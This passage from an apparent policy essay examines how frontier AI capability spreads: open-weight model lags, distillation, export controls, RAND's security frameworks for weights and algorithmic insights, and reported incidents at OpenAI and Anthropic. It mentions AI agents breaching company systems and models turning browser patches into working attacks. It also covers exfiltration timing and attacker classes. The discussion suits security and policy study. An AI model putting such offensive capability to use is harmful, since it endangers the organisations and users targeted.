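An attacker who can keep trying might accept a success rate of one in ten. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance, ten attempts would have a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, chance of at least one success, roughly what the best closed models achieved in a single attempt. The extra attempts would not cost much. AISI estimated that a full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it used for comparison. This supports Kapoor's premise that people can add ability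 without training anything.

The calculation is optimistic for the attacker. Ten attempts with one success are too few to estimate the rate accurately. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while in a real network nine noisy failures could easily expose the attacker. Repetition also wouldn't have helped much with the Chrome flaws, where K3 never reached the last step.

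GLM-5.3 supports Kapoor's premise in a different way. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". So a large improvement doesn't always need another pretraining run. But this one did need a laboratory that was good at post-training, and post-training is where distillation seemed most likely to be filling a gap in know-how. Closed developers can also use better scaffolds and more post-training, so these methods improve an old model but don't necessarily bring it closer to the newest one.

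### A falling price and a moving frontier

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The distinction matters because a fixed capability gets cheaper to reach every year, while the frontier gets more expensive.

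Suppose a model takes $100 million of computing to train today. If the computing needed keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates it did from 2012 to 2023, and chip prices stay the same, an equally good one would cost:

- $50 million after 8 months;
- $25 million after 16 months;
- $12.5 million after 24 months, an eighth of the original cost.

An actor with $12.5 million could therefore build today's frontier model in two years. But Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a frontier model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a new one would by then cost between $400 million and $1.2 billion. The actor's budget would have fallen from an eighth of the leader's to between a thirty-second and a hundredth. Better methods would let the actor do eight times as much with the same money, but the leader would benefit equally.

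At the same rate, a follower with a smaller computer would need 8 × log₂(leader's computing ÷ follower's computing) months to match a given model. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24, about a sixth as many. The formula predicts a gap of 21 months, which matches the actual gap between the two releases. V3 scored somewhat higher than GPT-4, 133 to 126.

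The formula does much worse with recent models. Epoch AI's rough figure for GPT-5, from August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of that, so by the formula it should have needed 28 months to catch up. It came out less than six months later and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150.

This ordinary fall in costs can't explain such a short lag. Methods may have improved faster since 2023, particularly for reasoning, and the estimate for GPT-5 could be well off. Moonshot is also one of the firms that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, and public benchmarks may overstate its models' abilities. Still, its engineers evidently knew how to get a lot out of limited computing. The general trend makes old models cheap for everyone, but a follower needs skill, copied data or both to stay within six months of the leader.

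### Downloading a model is not building one

Using these lags as evidence that capability spreads regardless has a more basic problem. They measure how soon somebody releases a comparable model for others to download, not how many organisations could build one.

In Epoch AI's data for early 2026, the leading open-weight models came from a handful of Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. When Moonshot releases its weights, a criminal group can run a model close to the frontier without learning how to train one. Open-weight models can therefore trail the frontier by only a short time even when very few people know how to train them, provided a few of those people release the weights.

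Meta's change of policy shows how much the gap between open and closed models depends on whether developers choose to release their weights. At the end of May 2026, the best closed model on Epoch AI's index scored about 159 and the best open-weight model about 152, a gap of nearly 8 points. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models but withheld those of Muse Spark, which came out in April and scored 155. If Meta had released them, the gap would have been about 4 points, even though nobody's ability to build a model would have changed.

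Chinese laboratories could make the same choice. The magazine Palladium suggests that they may be giving away a part of the business they can't monopolise, which hurts American rivals who have to recover the cost of training. A laboratory would have less reason to do this if its model were good enough to charge a lot for. Alibaba already offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. But Moonshot has since released K3, and Z.ai has released GLM-5.2, so there is no general move away from open releases yet.

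If they all stopped, anyone who already had K3 could still run it. Users would keep improving their scaffolds, and a few skilled groups might train the old models further. But the open lag would grow by about a month every month until somebody else released something better.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from August 2025, scored about 141 on the index. If it had still been the best model available for download in May 2026, the gap to the frontier would have been more than 18 points, or about 16 months of progress at the recent pace. The real gap would probably have been smaller, since newer models such as Google's Gemma 4 had no score yet, and Motif released its model in July.

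This would affect the three kinds of actor differently. A small group would lose its supply of new models, unless it stole them or used a paid service whose owner could monitor its use. A state with money but no laboratory would have to rely on foreign services or its own weaker models, and its engineers would have fewer published designs to copy. A state with strong laboratories would lose very little. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that rival states can match the frontier within months is well supported if they mean China. Frontier capability spreads to everyone else because a few companies keep deciding to let it spread, and their governments could take over that decision.

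### Anthropic's case that enforcement would work

Anthropic thinks the United States can widen the gap even with China. In a June 2026 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the company said that distillation helps China sooner reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model that spring (The Standard). In the letter, it also asked for tighter limits on chips and penalties for firms that copy models, and called distillation "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", according to Quartz (2026). Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Osmonbekov (2026) that existing export controls did not cover such copying (*Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

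Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a month earlier, predicts that closing the loopholes on chips and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It argues that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and that this advantage should compound as models take over more of the research. On this view, a shortage of chips would not push Chinese laboratories to out-invent American ones, whereas Kapoor thinks a block on distillation might.

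In its paper, Anthropic calls the talent at Chinese laboratories "world-class" and says that a lack of computing power holds them back. So Anthropic and Kapoor largely agree that know-how is no longer the barrier between the United States and China. They disagree about whether a government can limit access to chips and the copying of model answers enough to make a difference.

The record so far partly supports Kapoor. Lawfare notes that the gap narrowed during three years of chip controls. Anthropic replies that the controls had large holes. This is a fair reply, because the failure of leaky controls is weak evidence that tighter ones would fail, as with leaky defences against distillation. Moonshot's forecast that the time between its major releases would double without overseas chips is better evidence for Anthropic, but it is still only a forecast. After the November rule, press reports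 suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, which is more than Kapoor's few months but less than Anthropic's twelve.

Anthropic would also profit from weaker competitors, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. Even if Anthropic's forecast came true, a given ability would reach Chinese laboratories a year or two after it appeared in America. That delay could matter enormously in a contest between the two states, but it would only postpone criminals getting the same ability.

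### What a delay is worth

Toner proposes making good use of the delay, which she calls an adaptation buffer. This is the period after people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability but before bad actors can easily get it. Governments could use the time to prepare the operators of power grids and water systems, put the newest AI into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines.

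The buffer can be longer than the lag between closed and open models, because it starts when testers forecast an ability. If they saw it coming six months before the first model had it, and an open-weight model had it four months later, defenders would have ten months. Toner therefore favours better forecasting as well as limited efforts to delay release. She admits the buffer may still be too short, especially if several dangerous abilities arrive together or someone finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

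In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, published by the research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2026) models how such delays end. Each actor weighs a capability's value to it against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, including more that the government does not want to have it. The government has to watch or stop a growing number of these actors, which may eventually take more work than it can sustain, so controls can weaken even if nobody changes them.

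In Sytsma's model, controls fail only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Export controls and rules on cloud computing help by raising the cost of acquiring a capability. Given the eight-month halving, a control that doubled the cost would delay an actor with a fixed budget by roughly eight months, and a tenfold increase would delay it by about 27 months. Controls would have the most effect on actors that could only just afford the capability, while a state that valued it at billions would pay the higher price.

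This works much better for building a model than for running one. When a skilled laboratory publishes its weights, the cost of acquiring the model drops almost at once to the price of renting chips, and the slow decline that Sytsma describes no longer protects anyone. Sytsma also recommends investing in enforcement methods that don't become much more expensive as the number of actors grows. In the long run, he would control the other things an actor needs to cause harm with a model, since these may stay scarce after models are widely available.

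Kapoor and Narayanan list materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how as barriers to biological weapons. So even if know-how about AI spreads quickly, the need for laboratory skill could keep protecting people for some time. Hong and colleagues' trial of novices gives some support to this, although it used models from mid-2025.

Hacking presents fewer obstacles of this kind, because the model can do much of the skilled work itself. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. An attacker can do this without having the newest model or knowing how to train one, and defenders gain little from a six-month lead unless they get fixes to users faster.

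## What to protect first: RAND's two security frameworks

A developer that wants to keep its lead, or keep its model away from criminals, has to decide what to guard most closely. The research organisation RAND has published two detailed frameworks for making this decision. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to work out how to protect a finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run.

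### Why RAND started with weights

One reason was that a thief with the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only the model's architecture and hardware for inference. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which is what an efficient service might pay. On Hyperstack's rented cluster, a thousand tokens of Kimi K3's output cost about $3, roughly 600 times as much. A group with a few hundred questions could still afford that.

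Sella Nevo, who worked on both frameworks, told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that whatever else a thief would need after stealing the weights was "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing them. That seems right for a model of familiar design, but it understates the difficulty of using one as new as K3 without the serving code.

The other reason was that weights are easier to guard than most of a laboratory's secrets. The file is very large, and hardly anyone needs to read all of it. A developer can keep the copies on a few monitored servers and let staff use the model through an interface that doesn't release the weights. RAND also suggested physically limiting how fast data can leave those servers. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about 14 days to copy K3's 1.56-terabyte file, but less than a hundredth of a second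 to copy a two-page description of a training method.

RAND thought developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations, including giving fewer people access to the weights, within about a year. But in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that the necessary defences might take five years to develop.

### Ideas short enough to say aloud

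Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include methods for pretraining, post-training and inference among algorithmic insights, but exclude datasets and anything already public. Four properties affect how easily an insight leaks:

- its size and complexity;
- how many people need access to it for their work;
- where people keep it, such as in code, in slides or only in their heads;
- how much outsiders can work out by observing the model.

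Two other factors affect how much a thief would want the insight. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or a rival discovers it independently.

The clipping limit missing from DeepSeek's R1 paper, for example, was a single number, so anyone who could read the training settings could memorise it. It was also useful for training other models, but its shelf life was only about two months.

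Some far more valuable ideas are nearly as easy to pass on. The RAND researchers found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example of a valuable idea that is hard to defend is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Workshop participants said that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to leak.

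However, hearing an idea is not enough to make it work, as the failed attempts to learn laser-building from a go-between showed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that stolen AI weights give a thief a capability at once, whereas insights provide "the capacity to build frontier AI" only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineers.

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published would not have obtained a model, but could have used the method to improve every model they trained afterwards.

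### How the experts judged the threats

The framework for insights is based mainly on a workshop RAND held in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten contributed separately. They rated how feasible each type of attack was for attackers of different strengths, and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts in more depth.

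The resulting list has 44 types of attack, 38 of which came from the earlier framework for weights. The six additions include getting an employee to reveal secrets in conversation, exploiting what former employees know, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Participants worried most about people, and they thought even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

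The framework has five security levels, each aimed at a stronger attacker. Each level keeps the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the added defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with several days and up to $1,000 | Monitoring of important devices and networks |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
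| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments; screening of new staff; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet; shielded rooms; limits on travel |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Government-style clearance; no remote work; nobody in two top compartments |

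RAND claims less for the last level, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

Nearly all the participants were security specialists, and RAND lists only one under AI research. The group was therefore better placed to judge how an intruder might get in than whether a stolen idea would be useful. RAND deliberately did not estimate the harm from losing a particular insight, so a developer can't use the levels alone to decide what to protect first.

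The cheapest security levels, 1 and 2, stop the attackers who are least able to use a training method. A lone hacker with $10,000 can't train a frontier model. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop the states that can. Levels 1 and 2 are still worthwhile, because a hacker could sell the method to someone with more resources, and a state might well try the easy routes first.

### The recorder at OpenAI and the break-in at Anthropic

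On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in one of its conference rooms, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company then installed a camera, which filmed one of its engineers checking behind the television. The authorities arrested him on 9 October and charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

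A microphone can't capture a file of more than a terabyte, but it could record an explanation of why a training run failed. The listener would still miss whatever everyone in the room already knew and left unsaid. An experienced laboratory could probably fill in much of that, but a criminal group might not recognise which remark was valuable. The criminal complaint doesn't say what the engineer might have wanted to do with a recording.

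Later that month Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through third-party sales, personnel and IT software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral had not reached the weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

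Anthropic also said that Cathedral had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, as 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports. The two companies disagree about how serious the break-in was. Cathedral benefits from alarm because it sells security tools, and Anthropic has a reason to play it down. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He thought the problem was real and common, and that Anthropic could have handled it better.

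There is no evidence that the Slack messages contained a usable training method, but people had discussed advanced models on Slack, which was easier to enter than the places where Anthropic kept its weights. RAND had described this weakness. The risk from suppliers isn't new either. Nevo recalls that attackers, probably working for Russian intelligence, used software updates from SolarWinds to put back doors into 18,000 organisations.

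The break-in also suggests that RAND's attacker classes may soon be out of date. The classes are defined by people, time and money, but a small team with good AI agents might now do work that needed a larger team in May 2025. A developer that chose level 2 because it expected only lone hackers could face attacks of the kind RAND expected at level 3.

### What each theft would be worth

RAND distinguishes between using a model and being able to build one. This distinction allows a rough ranking of thefts by type of thief, though RAND doesn't make one itself. The ranking below assumes that a small group wants to run or adapt a model, that a state or firm without a laboratory wants to run one now and build its own later, and that a state with laboratories wants to get ahead. "Documents" means training methods and code, but not the weights.

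| Actor | Stolen weights | Stolen documents | Recruited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | High: it could never build the model | Low: it can't afford to train | Low, beyond one engineer to run the model |
| State or firm with chips but no laboratory | High: it can use the model at once | Low if they leave out essential skill, high if they don't | High if that skill is scarce |
| State with its own laboratories | High for several months | High until the methods go out of date | High for specific gaps, otherwise moderate |

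The order for each actor depends on how much skill the documents leave out. From most to least valuable:

| Actor | If tacit know-how is a strong barrier | If it is a weak barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Small group | Weights, staff, documents | Weights, documents, staff |
| State or firm with chips but no laboratory | Weights, staff, documents | Documents, weights, staff |
| State with its own laboratories | Staff, documents, weights | Documents, weights, staff |

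Against a small group, the order of protection after the weights hardly matters, because the group has too few chips to use a training recipe. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some post-training and inference methods are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a public model. A page on how to get an open-weight model to carry out longer attacks could therefore be more dangerous in criminal hands than a pretraining recipe worth billions to a rival company.

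The strength of the tacit know-how barrier matters most to a state or firm without a laboratory. If the barrier is strong, such an actor could have every document and still be unable to build a frontier model, much as Pakistan reportedly needed years to master a proven bomb design. It would do better to hire the ten to thirty experienced people it lacked. If the barrier is weak, the documents would let its own engineers build a model as good as the stolen one, and then its successors. But the weights would still be worth more than the documents in the first year, while the engineers were still training.

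A state with laboratories can use documents whether the tacit-knowledge barrier is strong or weak, because its engineers already have most of the general skill. If the barrier is strong, a few recruits would be more useful than documents, since they could also explain which methods had failed and how to interpret a bad run. Model weights rank lower because the state's own models would catch up within months, but they would rank first if the state wanted to start a hacking campaign next week.

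Weights would also help such a state build models. Its engineers could study them for clues to the design and distil the model using its full internal probabilities.

Protecting weights first therefore makes sense whether the barrier is strong or weak. Of the three, only the weights can be readily used by a small group. They are also valuable to everyone else and the easiest to secure. The serving code should get similar protection, since it could save a thief weeks or months of work on an unfamiliar design.

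The second priority does depend on the barrier. The DAPO and Motif results suggest that the barrier is weak between experienced laboratories, though Meta's recovery suggests that recruits can still supply something published methods don't. It seems much stronger for actors without a laboratory. Documents therefore need protection mainly from states like China, which are also the hardest to keep out. RAND says a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. That would leave the insights open to the states best able to use them, so it makes sense only if stronger protection would cost more than those states would gain.

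This ranking could change as models take over AI research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI to do a much larger share of that research within several years. K3 already did some work of this kind during its own development. The weights of a model that could do this research well would come with much of the know-how for building the next model. For any actor with enough chips, those weights would be worth more than either documents or staff.

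### What compartments cost

RAND's main defence for insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research into parts and letting each person see only the parts they need. At level 2 this is an informal habit. Level 3 adds named compartments with lists of authorised people, and level 4 uses encryption to separate them. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so a spy who got a job at the laboratory would learn only one part of how it builds its models.

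Strict compartments can reduce the know-how they are meant to protect, because honest employees would also learn only one part, and AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Motif's engineers, for instance, found that a published method for keeping training stable didn't suit their form of attention. If the attention design and the training method had been in separate compartments, each team might have seen a fault it couldn't explain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy in weapons programmes similarly stopped scientists from learning from one another.

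Other measures would disrupt staff's daily lives. Level 4 would require them to report certain relationships, work remotely only from approved places, and submit publications for review. It also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside computers, so a laboratory would have to host its own. Level 5 can include living on site.

Experts at the workshop largely agreed that such measures were costly but necessary for strong security, but disagreed on whether they were worth the cost. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for advanced physical defences such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most with an intelligence background considered them essential for defending against states.

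RAND gives no figure for how much compartments would slow research. If they slowed a laboratory by 10 per cent, for example, it would lose 1.2 months of progress over a year. Its lead would grow only if the secrecy set its rivals back by more than that. Secrecy about R1's training gained DeepSeek about two months at most, and only on one part of the work. A laboratory that mainly feared misuse might still accept the delay, because it would care less about its lead.

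The buildings and staff clearances for level 5 can take years to arrange, so they can't protect an idea that rivals will find in two months. They make sense only for a long series of secrets or for the few secrets that are likely to stay valuable.

### The case for openness

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should keep secret. They note that spreading a method for better medical reasoning is very different from spreading one that makes weapons easier to build. They consider it an open question how spreading methods that improve models generally would affect society overall.

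Publishing can benefit the company that does it. ByteDance published a new way of connecting a model's layers, DeepSeek extended it, and Motif adapted it for a very deep model. If ByteDance had kept the method secret, it would have denied its rivals something useful, but it would not have their two improvements to use now. Smaller projects gain even more, as the Swiss and Korean models showed.

Sharing a method openly makes most sense when others would soon find it anyway and its uses are mostly harmless. The case for sharing is much weaker if the method needs few resources and makes existing models better at hacking, because a small group could use it immediately and nobody could withdraw it.

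### "Born secret" research

Some people want governments to decide such questions. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies how countries could check that others were obeying an international ban on certain AI research. The ban would be part of an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until people could build it safely. He argues that limiting chips alone would not be enough, because better algorithms would let people do more with the chips they had.

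One of the 28 measures he considers is stopping the spread of existing algorithms and data. He cites as a precedent the "born secret" doctrine in the US Atomic Energy Act, which classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default. A similar rule for AI could cover a researcher's idea as soon as she had it, even if she worked at a university and had never seen a government secret.

The rule would be very hard to enforce. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Renting eight H100s from Hyperstack costs $16 an hour. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He also accepts that algorithmic secrets are often small and hard to protect, so the rule would delay forbidden projects at first but give no lasting assurance.

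Scher sees more promise in checking large training runs. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so a secret project would eventually want a large cluster to test its methods. Inspectors could review the code on known clusters for new and forbidden methods. This would limit the use of an idea even after it leaked, but not in data centres the inspectors didn't know about. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem.

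The number of people to watch is fairly small for now. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development. If tacit know-how is a strong barrier, a secret project would have to recruit from that group, and investigators could look for people who had changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would lose that clue once AI models could do the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model.
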